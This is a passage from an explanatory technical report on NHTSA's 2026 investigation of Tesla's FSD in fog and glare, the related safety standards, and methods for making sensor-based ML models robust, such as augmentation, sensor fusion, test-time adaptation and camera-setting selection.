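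The letter lists fifteen examples of Tesla's public messages and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". These messages are relevant to the alleged defect because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch for fog and so depends more on the warning.

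### Status in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including those about the radar document and photon counting, to 23 September. As of early December, there was no public sign that the investigation had led to a recall or been closed, and Tesla's answers had not been made public. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published in October, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility case.

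NHTSA did close two other Tesla matters in 2026 that are easy to confuse with this one. In July it ended an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 cars because the demonstrated hazard was low, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In December it rejected a petition about sudden acceleration and attributed the incidents mainly to driver error, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

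A recall might involve only a software update, as Tesla's did in December 2023, when it recalled 2.03 million cars over inadequate safeguards against misuse of its older Autopilot system. Digital Trends reports that NHTSA began examining the update four months later, after crashes in cars that already had it. If better software cannot make the cameras reliable enough in glare, Tesla could still restrict when drivers can use FSD.

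### The dispute over radar

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and later switched it off in cars that already had it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Musk has also argued that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain, and that a car with two kinds of sensor needs a way to choose between them when their readings conflict.

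In principle, a second sensor need not make an estimate worse. If a camera and a radar measure a distance with independent errors that average zero, and their standard deviations are σ_c and σ_r, the best weighted average has a standard deviation σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ_c² + 1/σ_r²

The best weighted average of the two sensors' readings always has a smaller error than either sensor alone. With a camera error of 2 metres and a radar error of 6 metres, the best average has an error of 1.9 metres. An equally weighted average has an error of 3.2 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. So adding radar makes the estimate worse only if the software gives it too much weight. The right weight is hard to find because a radar can be accurate for hours and then register a bridge or a metal sign as a stopped car.

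The choice also trades missed obstacles against false braking. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss a stopped car 20% of the time and the radar, independently, 10%. Suppose also that the cameras cause one false braking event per 10,000 kilometres and the radar causes three.

| Rule for braking | Stopped cars missed | False braking per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 20% | 1 |
| Either sensor detects an obstacle | 2% | About 4 |
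| Both sensors detect an obstacle | 28% | Almost none |

Tesla's argument has some merit if false braking is common and dangerous, since a driver behind may not stop in time. NHTSA's decision to close the braking case suggests that the danger was limited in those cars, but it is weak evidence of how a different system with radar would behave.

Critics reply that a machine need not share a person's limits. Jalopnik argues that the conditions that impair Tesla's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar, and notes that modern cars already use radar for functions such as adaptive cruise control. Jalopnik is right about radar but overstates lidar's reliability. Fog severely weakens lidar and dust can cause false readings, so lidar would help mainly against glare.

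Radar would probably have helped most in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, because metal vehicles reflect radio waves well. It is less clear that radar would have saved the pedestrian, because people reflect them much more weakly. The radar in the vehicle comparison described earlier often missed pedestrians, although newer radars have finer resolution.

Settling the dispute would require comparing the same software with and without radar in the same conditions, and the public record contains no such comparison. Tesla may have data close to this, because it sold cars with radar and then turned the radar off. NHTSA has asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change.

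### Limits of the crash evidence

The nine crashes show that a failure can happen, and their similarities suggest a common cause. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would also need to know how far cars had driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust. In both letters, it asks Tesla for mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Tesla's public figures do not provide this breakdown either. The company has said that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, but that figure includes all driving in any weather.

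Even with the right mileage, the estimate would be rough. If crashes occur independently, nine observed crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same amount of driving. If FSD had covered 50 million miles in poor visibility, for example, the rate would be 0.18 crashes per million miles, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.34. Counting any unreported crashes would raise the estimate.

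There is also no comparison with human drivers, who crash in fog and low sun too. A fair comparison would need the same roads, speeds and visibility, and the same rules for which crashes count. People may also postpone a journey in thick fog, or switch FSD off, which changes the mix of conditions. A human supervises every mile driven with FSD, so the crashes reflect the system and the driver together. NHTSA's case does not depend on FSD being worse than people, because a warning system that repeatedly fails in ordinary sunlight can be a safety defect even in a car that crashes less often than average.

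### ISO 21448 and sun glare

Sun glare can cause a crash even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

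The central idea is the triggering condition, a specific feature of a driving situation that exposes a weakness in the system and so leads to dangerous behaviour. The standard calls the weakness a functional insufficiency. In the case of glare:

1. The car turns west in the evening, and the low sun shines straight into the front camera. This is the triggering condition.
2. The sun saturates part of the picture, and the software does not flag the loss. These are two functional insufficiencies, one in perception and one in degradation detection.
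3. The car continues at 90 km/h towards a stopped vehicle, which is the hazardous behaviour.
4. If the driver does not brake in time, the car crashes.

Engineers can act at each point by shading the lens or adding a sensor, improving glare detection, making the car slow down, or warning the driver earlier. The standard also requires them to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone because the system usually works. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for a list of the kinds of misuse Tesla considered and Tesla's countermeasures.

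ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Low sun is a known hazard, so developers can test for it directly. Unknown hazards, such as low sun combined with a wet road and a white lorry, are harder to test for. Developers search for them with simulation, track tests and long road trials, and aim to show that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

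Showing that dangerous failures are rare through road trials alone can take more than a billion kilometres of driving. Suppose the target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million kilometres in glare. By the rule of 3/n from the discussion of rare errors, the developers need 30 million kilometres in glare without such a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets the target. If glare occurs in 2% of driving, they need 1.5 billion kilometres in total, and they may have to gather much of the evidence again after a major software change.

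### ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. For level D, a usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT. A camera computer could meet this target even if low sun saturated the image and hid the road every sunny evening, because saturation is not a hardware failure.

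Neither standard was written mainly for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data as well as from a specification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI in road vehicles. It gives guidance on setting safety requirements for an AI component, choosing and checking its data, testing it, and monitoring it after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard.

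| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | A malfunction | A function that is inadequate for the situation | Errors and inadequate outputs of an AI component |
| Example | A fault freezes the camera picture | The sun saturates a working camera | The training data contain too few pictures with low sun |
| Typical evidence | Failure rates, fault tests, backup systems | Tests of triggering conditions and a search for unknown ones | Coverage of the data, tests of the model, monitoring in use |

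For glare, a developer following ISO/PAS 8800 would specify the sun angles, road surfaces and windscreen conditions that the data must include, and explain why these are sufficient. NHTSA sought the same kind of evidence when it asked Tesla how many examples of glare, fog and dust its data contained. But the three ISO documents are voluntary in the United States, and NHTSA can pursue a defect whether or not a carmaker followed them.

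### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. Their instructions must state their accuracy. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws. Cars largely fall outside this duty, because the act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle approval system. When the European Commission writes new rules for AI safety components under that system, it only has to take requirements such as those in Article 15 into account. Article 15 therefore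 does not directly oblige a carmaker to prove that its cameras, or the software that monitors them, work when the sun is low.

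## Making models and sensors more tolerant

Developers can make a device more tolerant of fog, noise, ageing and unfamiliar cameras by training the model on more varied data, combining several sensors, adjusting the model during use, or changing how the sensor takes its readings. Training on more varied data adds almost no work for the device, because it happens before installation. The other three methods use the device's own time, memory or energy. Pittorino and Roveri argue that designers should subtract this resource use from the benefit, since adaptation draws on the same resources as inference.

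### Varied training data

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures. For each picture x with the correct answer y, the software picks a random corruption c, such as blur or noise, and a random strength. It then trains the model f to minimise the average of

ℓ(f(c(x)), y)

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The correct answer stays the same, so a foggy "30" sign still counts as "30". More elaborate methods aim for greater variety. AugMix blends several lightly altered versions of a picture, and DeepAugment passes the picture through a second network with randomly disturbed weights, which produces distortions that nobody designed by hand.

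Augmentation helps most with disturbances that resemble those in training. Ford and colleagues' noise training lowered accuracy in fog, and Michaelis and colleagues' training with artwork textures helped far more in simulated fog than in real snow. In one test, heavy augmentation slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES. To find out whether a gain carries over to other disturbances, a developer has to keep at least one kind of real disturbance out of the training data and test on it.

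Developers can also photograph known objects with the devices that will run the model. Cidon and colleagues got about 90% of the benefit of the full set from ten photos per type of object, taken with a second phone. At that rate, a product that runs on 20 phone models would need 1,000 photos for five types of object and 200,000 for 1,000 types. A software update that changes a phone's image processing could make some of these photos obsolete. The photos also come from new devices, so they don't show the effect of a lens scratched after two years.

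Pretraining on a very large dataset has worked best in conditions that nobody simulated. Baek and colleagues compared twelve models, including three of nearly the same size (87 to 90 million parameters) that were trained on very different datasets. The table shows the three models' accuracy on the original pictures and on auto-exposure photographs of a screen and of prints.

| Model | Pretraining data | Originals | Screen | Prints |
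|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet, about 1.3 million pictures | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP-b | About 2 billion pictures with captions | 94.3% | 66.1% | 38.8% |
| DINOv2-b | 142 million selected pictures | 93.6% | 74.5% | 44.5% |

On the originals, the two models trained on more data were only about 2 points ahead of SwinV2-B, but on the photographs they were 6 to 15 points ahead. Extra parameters alone made little difference, since SwinV2-S, with 50 million, scored within 0.1 points of the larger SwinV2-B on both sets of photographs. SwinV2-B and the two models trained on more data also differ in design and training method, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

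With 8-bit weights, a model of 90 million parameters takes up about 90 megabytes, which a phone can hold but a microcontroller cannot. Distillation transfers some of a large model's behaviour to a smaller one. The large model, the teacher, processes each training picture, and the small one, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct answer. Developers usually divide the scores s by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

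pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Scores of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 88%, 12% and 1% with T = 1, but 53%, 32% and 15% with T = 4. The higher temperature shows the student more clearly that the picture resembles the second answer more than the third. The teacher's output can also replace a human label, so developers can use unlabelled pictures from the field. But if the teacher misclassifies foggy pictures, the student learns the same mistakes.

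A small model distilled from a large one can lack much of the large model's tolerance, as the gap between the small and large versions of DINOv3 on ObjectNet suggests. That comparison doesn't show how the small model would have scored if it had been trained without a teacher.

### Several sensors

A car can combine data from its camera, radar and lidar at different points in the processing. In the simplest design, each sensor has its own model, which produces a list of objects and their positions, and software then matches the lists. If one sensor fails, the lists from the others remain intact. But each model discards weak evidence before the lists are matched, so a faint shape in the camera image and a faint radar echo from the same pedestrian may both be lost.

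Merging the data earlier preserves that evidence. Software can project each lidar point into the camera image, which gives some of the pixels a distance. Or separate networks can convert each sensor's data into features on a shared overhead map of the road, and a final network detects objects from the combined map. Both designs depend on accurate alignment. If a knock turns the camera by half a degree relative to the lidar, their data will be misaligned by about 0.9 metres for an object 100 metres away. A failed sensor can also corrupt the features that all later layers use.

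For a single quantity, such as the distance to a car, the best way to combine independent readings is to weight each one by the inverse of its error variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a camera estimates distance with a typical error of 2 metres and a radar with one of 1 metre. The camera's weight is then 0.2 and the radar's 0.8. If glare raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the correct weights change to about 0.01 and 0.99.

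| Situation | Weights (camera, radar) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, camera alone | 1, 0 | 2.0 m |
| Clear, radar alone | 0, 1 | 1.0 m |
| Clear, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 m |
| Clear, weighted by variance | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9 m |
| Glare, old weights | 0.2, 0.8 | 2.2 m |
| Glare, new weights | 0.01, 0.99 | 1.0 m |

With the old weights, the combined estimate in glare is more than twice as inaccurate as the radar alone, even though the camera has only a fifth of the weight. A failure of the better sensor causes a larger error. If the camera correctly measures the car ahead at 50 metres but the radar registers a false echo at 30 metres, the weighted average is 34 metres.

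A disagreement of 20 metres is about nine times the normal difference between these two sensors, so the software can easily detect a fault. To find the faulty sensor, it can use a prediction from earlier frames as a third reading. If the car was 51 metres away a tenth of a second ago and the gap was closing at 10 metres per second, the car should now be 50 metres away, and the software can ignore the radar. This works for sudden failures but not for slow drift, which gradually shifts the prediction too and so never appears as a jump.

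The benefit also shrinks when the sensors' errors have a common cause. If two equally good sensors have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average has a typical error of

σ·√((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging the readings of two equally accurate sensors reduces the error by 29% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.8. Fog degrades both cameras and lidars, so a second sensor helps most when it relies on different physics, as radar does.

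Experiments with missing or faulty sensors support the same caution. In Brandt and colleagues' test with simulated sensor faults, the neural network that estimated tyre temperature best on clean data became the least accurate once an input was faulty. The network had apparently learned to rely on readings that were no longer accurate, much like the software with the outdated weights.

Developers can reduce this dependence by hiding a randomly chosen sensor during part of the training, so that the model learns to work without it. Fan and colleagues trained their activity recognisers with simulated failures, and the best of them kept most of its accuracy when whole sensor units were missing. Developers can also give each sensor its own model and average the outputs for the sensors that still work, as in the system of wearables whose performance hardly fell when any one device failed. This requires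 running several models instead of one. Neither approach helps when a sensor failure goes undetected, because the software has to know which readings to leave out.

### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. The simplest form, Schneider and colleagues' correction, re-estimates the averages and standard deviations in the network's batch normalisation layers.

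Microcontrollers usually lack these layers. To save computation, developers fold each one into the weights of the layer before it, after which there are no stored averages left to replace. In *FORGE*, Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that re-estimation added 20.1 points of accuracy to a small network before folding and nothing afterwards. Their remedy is to keep two numbers for each feature: the average β and the standard deviation |γ| of its output on clean training pictures. The device tracks the current average μ and standard deviation s of each output y and replaces y with

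|γ| · (y − μ)/s + β

For example, if fog halves every output of a feature, it also halves μ and s, so the formula restores the original output. The correction is exact for disturbances that multiply a feature by a constant or add a constant to it, and approximate for others.

Rehan and colleagues ran the method on an ESP32-S3, a common microcontroller, with a ResNet-20 that recognises ten types of object. Accuracy on the most severe corruptions rose from 50.4% to 71.3%. For each picture, adaptation added 21.9 milliseconds to an inference time of 286 milliseconds. It also raised energy use per picture by 6.8%, adding 8.3 millijoules to 121.7, and needed about 12 kilobytes of extra memory. Adapting only three of the 21 layers gave 93% of the benefit on corruptions that were not used to choose those layers.

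Accuracy improved most on the kinds of image damage that had lowered it most. It rose from about 25% to 79% at low contrast and from 26% to 60% in Gaussian noise, but fell by 1 to 2 points on brightened pictures and JPEG compression, which had done little harm. These results come from batches of 64 pictures. A camera that processes one picture at a time has to average over roughly the last 640, which takes more than three minutes at this chip's speed. A robot that drives out of a tunnel into sunlight would use the wrong statistics for much of that time.

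### Entropy and model collapse

Tent, a method from 2021 that became the standard reference and that Nazar also uses, goes a step further. Besides re-estimating the statistics, it changes the scaling and offset values in the normalisation layers to make the model's predictions more decisive. It measures indecision by entropy,

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to answer c. Probabilities of 50% and 50% have an entropy of 0.69, and 90% and 10% have one of 0.33. After each batch of pictures, the software calculates how each of these values affects the average entropy and moves it slightly in the direction that lowers it. The assumption is that confident predictions are usually right.

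Entropy depends on how confident a prediction is, and not on whether it is correct. With two classes, let m be the score for "30" minus the score for "80" and p the probability of "30". A small step that lowers the entropy changes m in proportion to

m · p · (1 − p)

which is positive if m is positive and negative if m is negative. Every prediction moves further from the boundary, on whichever side it already is. A wrong prediction becomes more confidently wrong.

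The damage spreads because all the pictures share the same adjustable values. Suppose a batch contains 50 signs of each kind and fog has shifted the scores towards "80". The 50 "80" signs have scores of −1.5, and the model reads them correctly. Of the "30" signs, 30 have scores of +0.5 and 20 have scores of −0.5, so the model is right about 80 signs out of 100. Suppose the software then adjusts only a single offset, added to every score, with a step size of 1. The 70 signs on the "80" side outweigh the 30 on the other, and the offset becomes −0.10 after the first step and about −0.60 after the fifth. Every score is then negative and the model reads all the signs as "80", a failure researchers call model collapse. Accuracy has dropped to 50%, and further steps only increase the model's confidence.

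In *LeanTTA*, Dong, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested Tent and their own method on ResNet-18 with corruptions that changed either abruptly from picture to picture or gradually. They measured memory use on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer.

| Method | Pictures per update | CIFAR-10, abrupt | CIFAR-10, gradual | ImageNet, gradual | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 76.3% | 76.3% | 34.5% | 44.7 MB |
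| Tent | 1 | 9.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 48.0 MB |
| Tent | 64 | 69.6% | 78.4% | 45.4% | 101.1 MB |
| LeanTTA | 1 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 37.1% | 44.7 MB |

Tent did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10's ten classes when it used one picture per update. Entropy minimization may not be the only cause, because statistics from a single picture are also very noisy. With 64 pictures per update and gradual changes, Tent was clearly the best method in the table on ImageNet. However, it more than doubled memory use, because calculating each update requires storing the network's intermediate values.

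LeanTTA avoids collapse by never learning from its own predictions. For each picture, it mixes the stored statistics with the picture's own, relies more on the stored ones if the two differ greatly, and resets everything before the next picture. An 8-bit version used 11.2 megabytes, the same as without adaptation, and took 0.19 seconds per picture instead of 0.16. It raised accuracy under gradual changes from 75.9% to 78.8%. The gain is much smaller than FORGE's, but the starting accuracy was higher and LeanTTA needs only one picture to adapt.

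### Too few pictures and mixed disturbances

Researchers often test adaptation on thousands of pictures with the same disturbance, but few devices will encounter that many. In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) let models adapt once on a limited set of pictures and then tested them on others. In strong noise, a ResNet-26 was 27% accurate without adaptation. Tent did not improve accuracy with 512 pictures or fewer, but raised it to 46% with 8,192. SHOT, which groups similar pictures and gives each group a provisional label, raised it to 37% with 128 pictures and about 74% with 8,192. A sleep tracker that records one useful sample a night would need more than four months to collect 128.

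None of the methods helped significantly when the pictures contained a mixture of disturbances, and SHOT often made the model worse. SHOT's accuracy was 80% with a single disturbance but 39% when three overlapped in each picture. Danilowski and colleagues also noticed that the original model answered "frog" far too often on noisy pictures. Predictions with this kind of bias are a poor basis for a model to learn from. The bias also distorts tests, because the model looks more accurate if the test happens to include many frogs.

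Some networks are also more prone to failure than others. *NEO* (2025) reports that in a test on ResNet-50, its own method of re-centring the network's internal features improved accuracy, while all the other adaptation methods reduced it.

Wearables have a further complication, because consecutive readings usually show the same activity. If someone sits for an hour, the recent average describes sitting as well as the sensor. Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, treat this continuity as useful information. Their software predicts what the next reading's features should look like if the activity continues, and calculates a surprise between 0 and 1:

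λ = 1 − exp(−β·D²)

D is the distance between the expected and actual features, and β sets the sensitivity. When λ is small, the device favours its previous answer, and when λ is large, it checks which activity the features have moved towards. The method does not change the network's weights. The paper reports that it is more accurate than earlier methods and uses fewer resources.

### When to adapt

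A device can briefly compare the model's average confidence with and without adaptation, and keep the adapted version only if confidence rises. This check prevented all harm in three sets of tests by Rehan and colleagues, but it also blocked useful changes. It accepted adaptation for 12 of 15 corruptions with ten classes, five of 15 with 100 classes and none with 200 classes, where adaptation would have raised accuracy by 11 points. The 200-class model was so overconfident in its mistakes that the adapted version had lower average confidence despite being more accurate.

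Labelled pictures remove the need to rely on confidence. Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026), in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, describe smart glasses that adapt with the help of a phone:

1. The glasses summarise how much coarse and fine detail a frame contains in a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, and send only those to the phone.
2. The phone estimates which mixture of blur, noise and other disturbances would produce such a summary.
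3. It applies that mixture to stored pictures with known answers and retrains a small part of the model on them.
4. The glasses receive the changed values, about 22 kilobytes in the version that was timed.

This method raised the accuracy of a small network that detects people from 65.3% to 72.8%, while minimising entropy lowered it by 2.6 points. On ImageNet pictures with mixed corruptions, the method improved one network's accuracy from 38.0% to 59.3%, close to the 60.9% it reached when the phone was given the true mixture. Minimising entropy made two other networks collapse.

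A full update took 85 seconds with a laptop and about five minutes with a Samsung Galaxy S23. Corti and colleagues did not measure the phone's energy use. Because updates take this long, the method suits changes that last for hours better than sudden ones, such as walking from a shop into the street. It also covers only ten types of disturbance, and the test mixtures were among those used to train the phone's estimator. In fog or motion blur, which are not among the ten, the phone would choose the nearest match, and the adapted model could perform worse than the original.

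### Time and energy costs

Time spent on adaptation can mean missed frames. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, give a simple condition for when it pays. If a model is right with probability a₀ without adaptation, and the adapted version processes only a fraction α of the frames, it has to be right on more than

a₀ / α

of those frames. If a model is 50% accurate and adaptation makes it miss half the frames, not even perfect accuracy on the rest would be an improvement. FORGE easily meets the condition. If pictures arrive as fast as the chip can process them without adaptation, it handles 286/308, or 93%, of them. It therefore needs an accuracy above 54%, and it reached 71%.

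Slower methods often do poorly under time limits. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods under 16 sets of time limits and 15 corruptions. CMF was most often the best without time limits, but another method beat it in 211 of the 240 comparisons with them. No other method won consistently either, so a developer cannot use a published accuracy ranking to choose one.

Methods that don't calculate gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight, tend to need less time and memory. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports that its correction of a compressed vision transformer added 7% to the processing time on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and at most 0.17 megabytes of memory. Methods that do calculate gradients fit on the board only when they processed pictures in batches of 16 or fewer. *Efficient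 Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) describes a method that adapts to each picture separately. It added 87 milliseconds to the network's own 652, and memory use peaked at 696 megabytes.

Energy figures are much rarer than accuracy figures. A project summary in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026) described the energy cost of adaptation during inference as unknown and proposed a benchmark. FORGE's measurement partly fills that gap, but only for one small network on one chip.

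### Choosing camera settings for the model

Lens, a system by Baek and colleagues, adjusts how the camera takes the picture, whereas the methods above all work with a picture already taken. The camera photographs the same scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The model classifies every shot, and the device keeps the one with the highest confidence. This requires no retraining or labeled images. The chosen picture may look far too dark or too bright to a person.

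The table shows accuracy when Lens could choose among all 27 settings.

| Model | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, auto exposure | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 51.8% | 81.2% | 21.8% | 45.9% |
| DINOv2-g | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of twelve models | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

These are among the largest gains of any method in this section, though auto exposure did unusually badly in this laboratory. Three adaptation methods, Tent and two ways of re-estimating normalisation statistics, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on auto-exposure photographs of the screen from 39% to between 31% and 34%. They raised its accuracy on photographs of the prints from 13% to between 16% and 20%, compared with 35% for Lens.

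Extra shots take time, mostly because of slow shutter speeds. Using all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds, six random settings took 0.53 seconds, and the 18 settings with the shortest exposures took 0.16 seconds. For the screen, ResNet-18 scored between 73% and 74% with all three sets. For the prints, its accuracy fell from 34.6% with all the settings to 26.9% with six random ones and 25.1% with the 18 fastest, probably because short exposures collect too little light from objects that don't glow. A pedestrian walks about 3.6 metres in 2.41 seconds, so using all 27 settings is unsuitable for traffic.

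The reported delays also include only the time taken to capture the pictures. Baek and colleagues assume that the model processes all the pictures together without added delay, which is realistic on a large graphics processor. A microcontroller that needs 286 milliseconds per picture would take more than five seconds to process 18.

Lens chooses shots by the model's confidence, so it can fail when the model is confidently wrong about a bad picture. Confidence still worked much better than scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen was 74% when Lens used confidence, and at most 53% when it used any of four such scores.

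Im and colleagues developed a related method, MVP, for the vision-language model CLIP. It selects shots by the model's internal activations instead of its confidence. Developers first record the typical averages and variances of activations in the first three layers for ordinary ImageNet pictures. The device then takes several shots and keeps the five whose values are closest to these. It makes 64 cropped or mirrored versions of each, keeps the 3% with the lowest entropy (about nine in total), and chooses the answer by a vote among their predictions.

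With all 27 settings, MVP was 87.9% accurate on the screen and 67.3% on the prints. Lens followed by an adaptation method reached about 85% and 65%, and the best adaptation methods on auto-exposure pictures reached 58% and 42%. Most of the improvement came from having a suitable shot available. Using just the best match gave 86.9% and 66.7%, so voting over five shots added one point or less. The comparison has to use early layers, which respond to brightness and contrast. With all twelve layers, accuracy on the prints dropped to 18%.

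With 27 shots, MVP took about four times as long as auto exposure, even on a desktop graphics card. With six shots, it was nearly as fast as auto exposure and still scored 86.7% and 63.8%. Im and colleagues recommend MVP for static scenes where precision matters, such as fixed security cameras, industrial inspection and surgery. The gains from Lens and MVP have so far been shown only on flat pictures in one laboratory, and neither test measured a phone's energy use.

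### Which remedy suits which error

The right remedy depends on whether the information is still in the signal, and on how long the disturbance lasts.

| Type of error | Most suitable approach | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Collecting more light or averaging frames, plus training on noisy data | The scene moves, or the light is too weak |
| Lasting shift, such as a new camera or steady fog | Data from the target device, or re-estimated statistics | The shift changes quickly, or inputs are few |
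| Failed sensor | A different type of sensor, with fault detection and training on missing data | Both sensors share the cause, or nobody notices the fault |
| Lost information, such as saturated pixels | A new capture with other settings, or another sensor | The scene changes before the next capture |

Some of the table's categories overlap. Noise at a constant level is also a lasting shift, which explains why FORGE helped so much with it. Re-estimating the statistics can recover the parts of the signal that the network was processing incorrectly, but not the detail that the noise has hidden.

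Adaptation is a risky response to a failing sensor. Suppose a thermometer in a cold store slowly drifts upwards and the software keeps re-centring its readings on their usual average. The correction removes the drift, but it would also remove a real rise in temperature, and the alarm would not sound while the goods spoiled. Re-centring is safe only when developers know that the average should stay the same. Flipped bits in memory call for hardware protection such as error-correcting codes, because none of the four approaches repairs them.

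The approaches can also reinforce one another. In the photographs of prints, the standard ResNet-50 was 17.6% accurate under auto exposure. Lens alone raised this to 43.3%, and a version trained with heavy augmentation and a larger training set reached 36.2% without Lens. Together they reached 65.1%, slightly more than adding the separate gains would give. Better training adds no work for the device during use, so it is the natural place to start, and the device can take extra captures only when the model's first answer is uncertain.
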